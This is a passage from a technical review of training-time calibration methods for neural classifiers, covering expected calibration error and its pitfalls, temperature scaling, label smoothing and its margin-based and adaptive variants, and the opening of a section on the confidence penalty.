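# Calibrating classifiers during training: label smoothing, confidence penalties and related objectives

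## Calibration and the two places it can be done

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animal species. Most classifiers assign a probability to every class, and the probability of the predicted class is the model's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 800 of them are correct. Calibration matters when decisions depend on the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

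An accurate model can still be badly calibrated, and neural networks trained in the ordinary way tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct this after training, by adjusting the finished model's probabilities, or during training, by changing the objective that the network minimises. Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss all change the objective.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

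A network with K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an image gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts cat with confidence 0.665. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The logit gap is the difference between the correct class's logit and a wrong class's logit.

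The standard training loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural log of the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the label is cat, 1.41 if it is dog and 2.41 if it is fox.

Two related quantities recur below. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out a distribution is. With three classes, it ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 = 1.10, when the classes are equally likely. In the example it is 0.83. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q, and is zero only when they are equal. It depends on the order of the two distributions. If u is the uniform distribution, KL(p‖u) is 0.27 in the example and KL(u‖p) is 0.31.

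The cross-entropy between a target distribution q and the model's prediction p is −Σ qₖ ln pₖ = H(q) + KL(q‖p). An ordinary label puts all of q on one class, so H(q) is zero and the loss keeps falling until the model also puts all its probability on that class.

### Measuring calibration, and how the measure misleads

A perfectly calibrated model satisfies P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. No finite test set can check this directly, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence; a calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

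ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Ten predictions in two bins are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.625 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.900 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.14 |

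The ECE is 0.19, or 19%.

The ECE is easy to misread, partly because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) and Horowitz and Gal's *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) both point this out. For example, a bin might hold 100 predictions at confidence 0.82, of which 98 are correct, and 100 at 0.98, of which 82 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.16.

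The result also depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gets an ECE of 0.104 from nine predictions in five equal bins; the same predictions in ten bins give 0.176. Larger test sets reduce the effect but don't remove it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measures the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and finds relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's reported confidences cluster at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. According to *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), two earlier studies found that the number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

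A more serious problem for anyone comparing training objectives is that a useless model can have a perfect ECE. Pavlovic imagines a dataset of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every example has an ECE of zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a subtler version, which keeps a model's predicted classes but replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. This also reduces ECE to zero, but the confidences no longer separate reliable predictions from doubtful ones.

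Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that a predictor reporting the true probabilities can get a worse calibration score than one that always reports their average. In their example, the true probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that reports each one exactly gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3 when every distinct prediction forms its own group, because each group then holds a single outcome of 0 or 1. A predictor that always reports 0.5 gets only sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Coarser bins reduce this gap, but they prove that replacing all predictions with their average never raises the measured error, for ECE and for the other calibration measures then known. Their alternative measure splits the predictions in two at a random boundary, squares the summed error on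 each side and averages over boundaries. Its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities.

ECE also ignores the probabilities of all classes below the top one. Two models may give "nothing on the road" the same confidence while one puts the remainder on "animal" and the other on "person", and ECE treats these outputs as the same. Stricter definitions require calibration of each class's probability, or of the whole vector. ECE is still the usual metric, but a low value is informative only alongside a measure on which a constant predictor cannot do well.

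### Proper losses

ECE is usually reported with negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is cross-entropy averaged over test data, and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as zeros and a one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) uses a comparison that shows what these two metrics add. On a dataset split evenly between two classes, one model always predicts 50%. Another predicts 80% for half the inputs and 20% for the other half, and both predictions match the actual frequencies. Both models are calibrated and have an ECE of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score (0.16 against 0.25) and a lower NLL (0.50 against 0.69). It scores better because its predictions have higher resolution, the extent to which predictions separate inputs with different outcomes.

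However, neither score measures calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated model still has a positive NLL if the outcomes are uncertain, and either score may improve because of better accuracy alone. NLL also has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled test examples can dominate the average if the model assigns tiny probabilities to their recorded labels.

Both scores are proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true class probabilities. They are also strictly proper, meaning that no other prediction does as well. If the true chance of a class is 0.7, expected cross-entropy is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.63 for 0.6 and 0.76 for 0.9. Expected absolute error, by contrast, is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1, so minimising it pushes a model towards overconfidence. ECE is not proper either, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, and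 nor are label smoothing and focal loss, although an improper training loss can still leave a network better calibrated, for reasons covered under focal loss. Horowitz and Gal choose among training settings by NLL on validation data because strong smoothing can lower ECE while making accuracy and NLL worse.

### Why a proper loss still produces overconfidence

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but networks that minimise it come out overconfident. Strict propriety concerns the expected loss over the whole population of inputs and labels, while training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. In that sample, a given image typically appears once with one label, and a large enough network can fit nearly all of the labels. After that, there are no more training mistakes to remove, so the loss can fall further only if the logit gaps grow.

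Multiplying the logits from the earlier example shows the effect. For the last column, we assume that the network is later given new images with these same logits, two thirds of them cats and one third dogs.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence in cat | Loss if cat | Loss if dog | Average loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.81 |
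| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 1.35 |

On a training set where the cat label is always right, enlarging the logits always lowers the loss, so no finite logits reach the minimum. On the new images, the model still predicts "cat" and its accuracy stays at two thirds, but its confidence rises to 0.98 and the average loss nearly doubles.

Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, test NLL rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities, but the error rate alone gave no reason to stop training. A network of this design, which skips layers at random during training, had an ECE of 12.7%, and a plainer one of the same depth had 16.5%. LeNet, an older and smaller five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.9% but a far higher error rate. ECE also grew with depth and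 width, and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models of the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and concluded that model size and the amount of pretraining do not fully explain the differences. Overconfidence can also arise without overfitting. Lane cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. The mechanism in the table is real, but the size of its effect depends on the architecture and the training recipe, so a current model's error has to be measured rather than assumed to be 16%.

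### Recalibration after training

The simplest repair shrinks the logits again. Temperature scaling divides all of them by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. It also proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves all predictions unchanged.

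Choosing T requires labelled data that the network has not trained on. With the weights frozen, the engineer runs the network over this held-out set and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL. This one-dimensional search takes a fraction of a second. At the best temperature, the average NLL on the held-out labels equals the average entropy of the adjusted predictions. In the table's last row, the NLL is 1.35 and the entropy is 0.09. A temperature of about 3.2 brings both to 0.73 and lowers confidence in "cat" from 0.98 to 0.73. That is still above the true two thirds, because adjusting T alone cannot remove the probability left on "fox", which never occurs.

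The loss that produced the overconfidence can also remove it when it is used to fit only the temperature T, on examples the network has not memorised. A single parameter fitted to such data has little room to overfit. But if the held-out set is so small that the network classifies all of it correctly, the best T approaches zero and makes the model even more confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

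Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images to fit the temperature T, and temperature scaling cut the ECE of their plainer 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, which the method requires because the fitted T is right only for inputs like those in the held-out set. Temperature scaling also moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

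### Self-calibration

The alternative is to calibrate the classifier through its training objective. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, call this self-calibration, following a 2023 survey on models that can decline to answer. They define it as calibration that happens during training, without a separate calibration phase. Sanguin, Pakrashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks*, use the term in the same sense, in contrast to "post-calibration". The term is not yet common. Horowitz and Gal use "train-time" and "post-hoc" for the two kinds of method, and Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, classifies most of the training objectives as regularisation.

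Methods that calibrate during training can still need held-out data, even without a separate calibration phase. The method of Sanguin and colleagues reweights the training examples according to a loss on a validation set, and even a plain entropy penalty has a strength to choose, usually by validation. An engineer can also combine the two approaches by fitting a temperature to a network trained with label smoothing. A temperature changes only how sharp the final probabilities are, whereas a new objective changes every weight in the network, so it may raise or lower accuracy and alter which inputs get the higher confidence.

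Li and colleagues adopted the distinction between self-calibration and recalibration because of continual learning, in which one model trains on data that arrive in sequence while their distribution changes. Recalibration is done after training finishes, which never happens on an unending stream. Self-calibration uses an objective that acts at every training step, so they call it inherently compatible with continual learning.

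## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes only the training labels. With an ordinary label, more confidence in the labelled class always lowers the loss. Smoothing takes a small share, ε, of that class's weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the loss is lowest at a confidence below 1. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to make an image classifier more accurate. Researchers only later studied the method's effect on calibration.

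### The smoothed target and its loss

Let q be the ordinary label, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The smoothed target is

q′ₖ = (1 − ε)qₖ + ε/K

The target probability is 1 − ε + ε/K for the labelled class, which includes its share of the uniform part, and ε/K for each wrong class. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a cat is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and fox.

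Training minimises the cross-entropy between q′ and the prediction p. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss splits into two parts. With CE short for cross-entropy and u again the uniform distribution, it becomes

L = (1 − ε) CE(q, p) + ε CE(u, p)

The first part is the ordinary loss with slightly less weight. The second is the average of −ln pₖ over all classes, which grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. This average equals ln K + KL(u‖p), whereas the confidence penalty uses the divergence in the opposite order, KL(p‖u).

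The logits from the first section show the two parts working against each other.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence in cat | CE to the label | CE to uniform | Smoothed loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.34 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| 3.33, 0, 0 | 0.933 | 0.07 | 2.29 | 0.29 |

Doubling the first row's logits lowers the smoothed loss, but doubling them again raises it. Ordinary cross-entropy falls both times. The smoothed loss is lowest at the logits in the last row.

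The gradient gives the same result in a more general form. Because the target sums to 1, the loss equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ q′ₖzₖ, and its derivative with respect to a logit is the prediction minus the smoothed target:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − q′ₖ

Gradient descent raises a logit when the derivative of the loss with respect to it is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive. With an ordinary label, the derivative for the labelled class is pₖ − 1, which is negative however large the logit is. With the smoothed label and logits of 8, 4 and 0, the derivatives are +0.048, −0.015 and −0.033, so the next training step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two.

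### Confidence and logit gap at the minimum

Suppose the labels are clean, meaning that every input has one correct class and its label always names that class. All the derivatives are then zero when p = q′, which fixes both the confidence and the logit gap:

confidence = 1 − ε + ε/K

logit gap = ln[(1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

For 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the confidence is 0.91, each wrong class has probability 0.01, and the gap is ln 91 = 4.5. For 100 classes and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 0.9505 and the gap is ln 1,901 = 7.55. The gap grows with the number of classes because each wrong class gets a smaller share of ε.

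Some versions of the method divide ε among the wrong classes only, which changes the gap to ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ε = 0.1, both formulas give 9.1. Trained networks come close to these values. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two ImageNet networks, one with smoothing and one without, and measured the gap between the top logit and the average of the rest on validation images. The smoothed network's gaps centred on the theoretical value, and it had fewer extreme gaps than the other network.

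At the minimum, all the wrong classes also have the same probability. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, derive this from Jensen's inequality: for a fixed total probability on the wrong classes, the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities is highest when those probabilities are equal. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the labelled class's probability, so a network may give a cat photograph a much higher score for "dog" than for "fox" without increasing the loss. Smoothing penalises that difference even when it reflects a real resemblance.

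When the labels are uncertain and η is the vector of true class probabilities, the expected loss is lowest at (1 − ε)η + ε/K rather than at η. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, predicting 0.64 for a class with a true probability of 0.7 minimizes the loss. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore be underconfident about its likely classes. For this reason, Horowitz and Gal keep plain cross-entropy in their method and add a separate penalty on differences between the predictions for similar inputs.

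Smoothing can still improve calibration if this downward bias roughly offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment. The formula doesn't guarantee it, because ε is a constant that the engineer picks before training, and the target confidence is the same for a sharp photograph and a blurred one.

### From an accuracy trick to a calibration method

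Szegedy and colleagues derived the smoothed target from a form of random label noise that keeps each label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaces it with a class drawn at random. The smoothed target is the average label under this procedure, so training on it has the effect of the noise without the randomness. They proposed smoothing because a network that assigns full probability to every training label may not generalise, and because large logit gaps, combined with a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, make the network slow to adapt. With ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, smoothing reduced top-1 error from 23.1% to 22.8%. They did not report calibration.

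The method spread to speech recognition and machine translation before anyone could explain well what it did. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) gave the first evidence of its effect on calibration. They measured ECE with 15 bins for two image classifiers and a Transformer translation model, which is also a classifier because it picks each token (a word or word fragment) from a fixed vocabulary. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling to networks trained with ordinary labels.

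| Task | Network | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| English to German | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed between half and five sixths of the calibration error. Temperature scaling did slightly better in all three cases, although Müller and colleagues say they did not tune ε extensively on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 and translation figures come from validation data rather than a separate test set, which may make both methods look better than they are. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

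Translation was a more revealing test than image classification because calibration affects its output. An image classifier's answer depends only on which class has the highest probability. A translation system uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares their total probabilities, so badly calibrated probabilities can lead it to choose a worse sentence. Earlier work on the Transformer had found that smoothing raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8, but made the model's likelihoods worse.

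Müller and colleagues checked whether better calibration explained the gain in translation quality by varying the temperature of both models. Raising the temperature of the model trained on ordinary labels lowered its ECE and improved its BLEU score a little, but never to the level of the smoothed model. Changing the smoothed model's temperature made both its calibration and its BLEU score worse. Calibration therefore explains only part of the gain. The model trained on ordinary labels had the better NLL at every temperature they tried, so the smoothed model's low ECE went together with a worse score on a proper loss. Smoothing gives some probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000, including implausible ones, and this raises the NLL.

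### Tight clusters in the last hidden layer

The same experiments showed that smoothing also changes the network's internal representation. A classifier turns each input into a vector x in its last hidden layer, then computes the logit for class k from x and a learned weight vector wₖ, which acts as a template for the class. The squared distance between the two is

‖x − wₖ‖² = x·x − 2x·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ

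The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a smaller distance. The smoothed loss favours a high logit for the correct class and equal logits for all the wrong ones, which places x near the correct template and equally far from all the others.

Müller and colleagues showed this by choosing three classes and projecting the hidden vectors onto the plane through their templates. With ordinary labels, each class formed a broad cloud, but smoothing shrank the clouds to tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. One plot used two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, along with tench, a fish. With ordinary labels, the poodle images varied continuously in their distance from the tench cluster, which showed how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of that variation.

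Müller and colleagues were somewhat surprised that a network with such tight clusters is better calibrated. Part of the reason is that the clusters are looser on validation images than on training images, and spread towards the centre of the triangle, which gives the network a range of confidences. Guo, Ross and colleagues later trained networks for 800 passes over the data and confirmed that smoothing makes the clusters form faster and end up tighter. They also found that excessive tightness on its own leads to overconfidence, even in wrong predictions. They attribute the better calibration to smoothing's other effect, which is to limit the size of the weights and hidden vectors, and therefore of the logits.

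### The cost for distillation

The lost variation matters in knowledge distillation, where a small network (the student) trains on the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to the same inputs. These probabilities contain more information than the labels because they also show which wrong classes an input resembles. Engineers often soften the teacher's outputs with a temperature above 1, so that the small probabilities are large enough to influence the student.

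Müller and colleagues trained two teacher networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One used ordinary labels and dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the other used label smoothing instead of dropout. The smoothed teacher had a lower test error (0.59% against 0.67%), but the student trained on its outputs had a higher error than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%).

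A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, gave a similar result. At the temperatures tested, students of the teacher trained on ordinary labels were more accurate than the same small network trained directly with smoothing. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than the directly trained network and sometimes did worse, even though these teachers were more accurate than the one trained on ordinary labels.

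To measure this loss of information, Müller and colleagues took 600 training images of aeroplanes and dogs and estimated the mutual information between the image and the difference between its logits for the two classes. The maximum is ln 600 = 6.4, reached when the difference identifies the exact image. If all images of a class give the same difference, only the class can be recovered and the value is ln 2 = 0.69. The estimate rose early in training and then fell. It fell further with smoothing, to just above ln 2, at which point the teacher's logits contained little information beyond the labels.

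In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion that smoothed teachers are bad teachers. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet at a temperature of 1. The student reached 71.8% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 71.4% with an unsmoothed one. They agreed that smoothing erases information but argued that most of it concerns classes that are easy to tell apart. The tighter clusters also move similar classes, such as the two poodles, further from each other, which helps the student with classes that are hard to tell apart.

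Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced much of the disagreement to the temperature. They repeated the ImageNet experiment at several temperatures and got these accuracies for the ResNet-18 student:

| Temperature | Teacher with ordinary labels | Smoothed teacher (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
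| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |

In practice, a smoothed teacher still gives some wrong classes more probability than others. For example, it gives a standard poodle somewhat more probability of being a miniature poodle than of being a submarine. A higher temperature enlarges this difference, and the student learns to place the two poodles close together again, which undoes the separation that smoothing produced. The MNIST result fits this account, because Müller and colleagues trained that student by matching logits, which is equivalent to using a high temperature.

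The account fits their CIFAR-10 result less well, since the smoothed teachers there used a temperature of 1, but the ordinary teacher could use whichever temperature suited it best. Chandrasegaran and colleagues' own figures suggest that the difference is small when each teacher uses its best temperature. On a set of bird photographs, a compact student reached 81.9% with the ordinary teacher at its best temperature of 2 and 81.7% with the smoothed teacher at its best temperature of 1. Smoothing does erase information, but how much this hurts a student depends on the task and the temperature.

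### The wrong predictions and the uniform target

Later variants change the examples or the logit gaps on which smoothing acts. Their starting point is a third way to write the loss. If z_y is the logit of the labelled class and z̄ is the average of all the logits, then

L = CE(q, p) + ε(z_y − z̄)

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, use this form to show what happens when the network gets a training example wrong. The added term pushes down the logit of the labelled class, which is already too low, and leaves the wrong top logit without any extra penalty. The full loss still raises the correct logit in such a case, but less strongly than ordinary cross-entropy would. *MaxSup* replaces z_y with the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to:

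L = CE(q, p) + ε(z_max − z̄)

For correct predictions, *MaxSup* is the same as label smoothing. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.2% accuracy with ordinary labels, 75.9% with smoothing and 76.1% with *MaxSup*, so nearly all the gain came from the part the two methods share. These experiments concern accuracy and internal representations, and Zhou and colleagues define overconfidence by the top prediction rather than by a calibration metric. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) finds that smoothing harms the ranking of predictions and attributes this to the same asymmetry, in which smoothing holds the top logit down more when the prediction is correct.

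The uniform distribution can also be a poor choice, because it gives a rare class as much of ε as a common one. Szegedy and colleagues proposed giving each class a share in proportion to its overall frequency, although their experiments used equal shares. Shen and colleagues tested smoothing on three image collections in which a few classes have most of the examples. It lowered accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point.

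### Margin-based label smoothing

The term ε(z_y − z̄) is linear in the logits, so its pull towards smaller gaps is as strong at a gap of 1 as at a gap of 20. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) see this as a flaw because the term keeps pushing the logits towards equality, where the prediction carries no information, even when the gaps are already modest. They show that KL(u‖p) differs from the average distance between the top logit and the others by at most ln K, so label smoothing is close to a linear penalty on those distances.

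Their alternative leaves distances alone up to a margin m and penalises only the excess:

L = CE(q, p) + λ Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

They fixed λ at 0.1 and chose m on validation data, which gave 6 for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of newsgroup posts, and 10 for the other datasets. On clean labels, cross-entropy widens each gap until it reaches m, where the penalty stops it. With 10 classes and m = 6, the confidence at that point is 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁶) = 0.978. Ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.05 stops at 0.955. The margin version allows more confidence on easy examples and doesn't push predictions towards uniformity when the logits are already close together.

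Liu and colleagues compared ECE on several tasks, including segmentation, in which the network classifies every pixel of an image.

| Data | Network | Ordinary labels | Label smoothing | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 5.85% | 2.79% | 1.16% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.73% | 3.17% | 1.64% |
| CUB (bird species) | ResNet-101 | 6.75% | 5.16% | 2.78% |
| PASCAL VOC (segmentation) | DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 | 8.26% | 9.35% | 7.94% |
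| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Convolutional network | 22.75% | 8.07% | 5.40% |

The margin version had the lowest error in every row. Its accuracy on the four classification tasks ranged from one point below ordinary smoothing to 0.8 points above it. Ordinary smoothing made calibration worse on the segmentation task.

Two details weaken the comparison. First, Liu and colleagues tuned the margin for CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and several other datasets but took ε = 0.05 for ordinary smoothing from earlier papers. With an untuned margin of 20, the new method's ECE was 3.05% on CIFAR-10 and 2.99% on Tiny-ImageNet, about the same as ordinary smoothing. Second, the improvement on CIFAR-10 is smaller under adaptive ECE, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin. They reported an adaptive ECE of 3.18% for the new method and 3.85% for ordinary smoothing.

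Their experiments also show that a fixed ε can easily be too large. On Tiny-ImageNet, smoothing with ε = 0.05 improved on ordinary labels, but ε = 0.1 raised the ECE to 6.5% and ε = 0.3 to 18.0%, while accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%. Strong smoothing had made the model underconfident instead of overconfident. Neither ordinary smoothing nor the margin version can correct an underconfident prediction, because both only lower confidence.

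### Smoothing in both directions

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, adjust the amount of smoothing for each example at each training step, so that an underconfident example can get less than the standard amount. The smoothing for example i is

εᵢ = ε · 2σ(β · ψᵢ · γᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps εᵢ between 0 and 2ε, and β sets how strongly it varies.

The number γᵢ estimates how confident the network is. To compute it, the method adds up the absolute values in the example's last hidden vector, which tend to be large for clear images and small for poor ones. It uses these values rather than softmax probabilities because most softmax probabilities on training data are close to 1 and barely differ. It then subtracts a running average from the sum and divides by a running standard deviation, so that γᵢ compares the example with others at the same stage of training.

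The number ψᵢ is either +1 or −1 and comes from a small additional network, the gate, which reads the logits. When ψᵢ is +1, examples with higher estimated confidence get more smoothing, which counters overconfidence. When it is −1, they get less. With ε = 0.05 and β = 4, an example half a standard deviation above average gets εᵢ = 0.088 in the first case and 0.012 in the second. The loss is then the usual one with εᵢ in place of ε:

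Lᵢ = (1 − εᵢ) CE(q, p) + εᵢ CE(u, p)

A second version replaces CE(u, p) with the margin penalty. The gate learns through the training loss and needs no validation data. However, that loss does not compare confidence with accuracy, so the gate's +1 and −1 do not directly measure over- and underconfidence.

Bahavan and colleagues report the following ECE values. The smoothing results are averages over three training runs, and the figures for ordinary labels come from an earlier paper with the same set-up.

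| Data and network | Ordinary labels | Label smoothing | FedLAS | Margin-based | FedLAS with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85% | 3.59% | 1.29% | 1.21% | 1.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.74% | 3.07% | 1.56% | 1.38% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59% | 5.42% | 4.29% | 5.00% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94% | 6.08% | 7.48% | 6.10% | 4.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73% | 2.56% | 1.77% | 1.45% | 1.22% |
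| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97% | 2.04% | 2.56% | 1.81% | 1.55% |

FedLAS gave better calibration than plain smoothing in four of the six settings and worse in the other two, both with the larger network. Adding it to the margin version improved calibration in all six, but by less than 0.3 points outside CIFAR-100. Average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points in both versions. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling of a network trained with ordinary labels still had the lowest calibration error, at about 3%.

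A separate breakdown of the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts tests the claim that the method works in both directions. On CIFAR-100, adding FedLAS to the margin version reduced the overconfident part from 2.62% to 2.27% and the underconfident part from 2.38% to 2.15%, so most of each remained.

Plain FedLAS did better on harder tasks with fine-grained classes. With a vision transformer, it cut the ECE of plain smoothing from 20.5% to 12.4% on aircraft models and from 5.4% to 2.9% on bird species. On the aircraft task, adding FedLAS to the margin version raised ECE from 21.9% to 24.0%. Each result comes from a single training run.

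Results on the CUB bird photographs also vary between laboratories. Liu and colleagues and Bahavan and colleagues both trained a ResNet-101 on this collection. Liu and colleagues got a lower ECE with the margin version (2.8%) than with ordinary smoothing (5.2%), while Bahavan and colleagues got a higher one (5.6% against 3.5%). Bahavan and colleagues used the same margin of 10 but a penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and even their network trained on ordinary labels had an ECE of 12.1%, against 6.8% in the earlier study. Differences of two or three points between smoothing variants are thus no larger than the differences between two groups using the same method.

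## The confidence penalty

The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss, so that a more spread-out prediction is penalized less. Unlike label smoothing, it doesn't change the labels. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions. Researchers in that field add the entropy of the program's choices to its objective so that it keeps exploring instead of settling early on one action. In a classifier, the same term discourages the near-certain predictions that come with overfitting.

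### The loss and its gradient

The penalised loss is

L = CE(q, p) − βH(p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit is

∂H/∂zₖ = pₖ(−ln pₖ − H)

The quantity −ln pₖ is large for an unlikely class, and H is its average over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket is therefore negative for the most likely class and positive for unlikely ones, so entropy rises when the top logit falls and the others rise. The factor pₖ in front makes the effect small for any class whose probability is already close to zero. The derivative of the whole loss is

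∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ − βpₖ(−ln pₖ − H)

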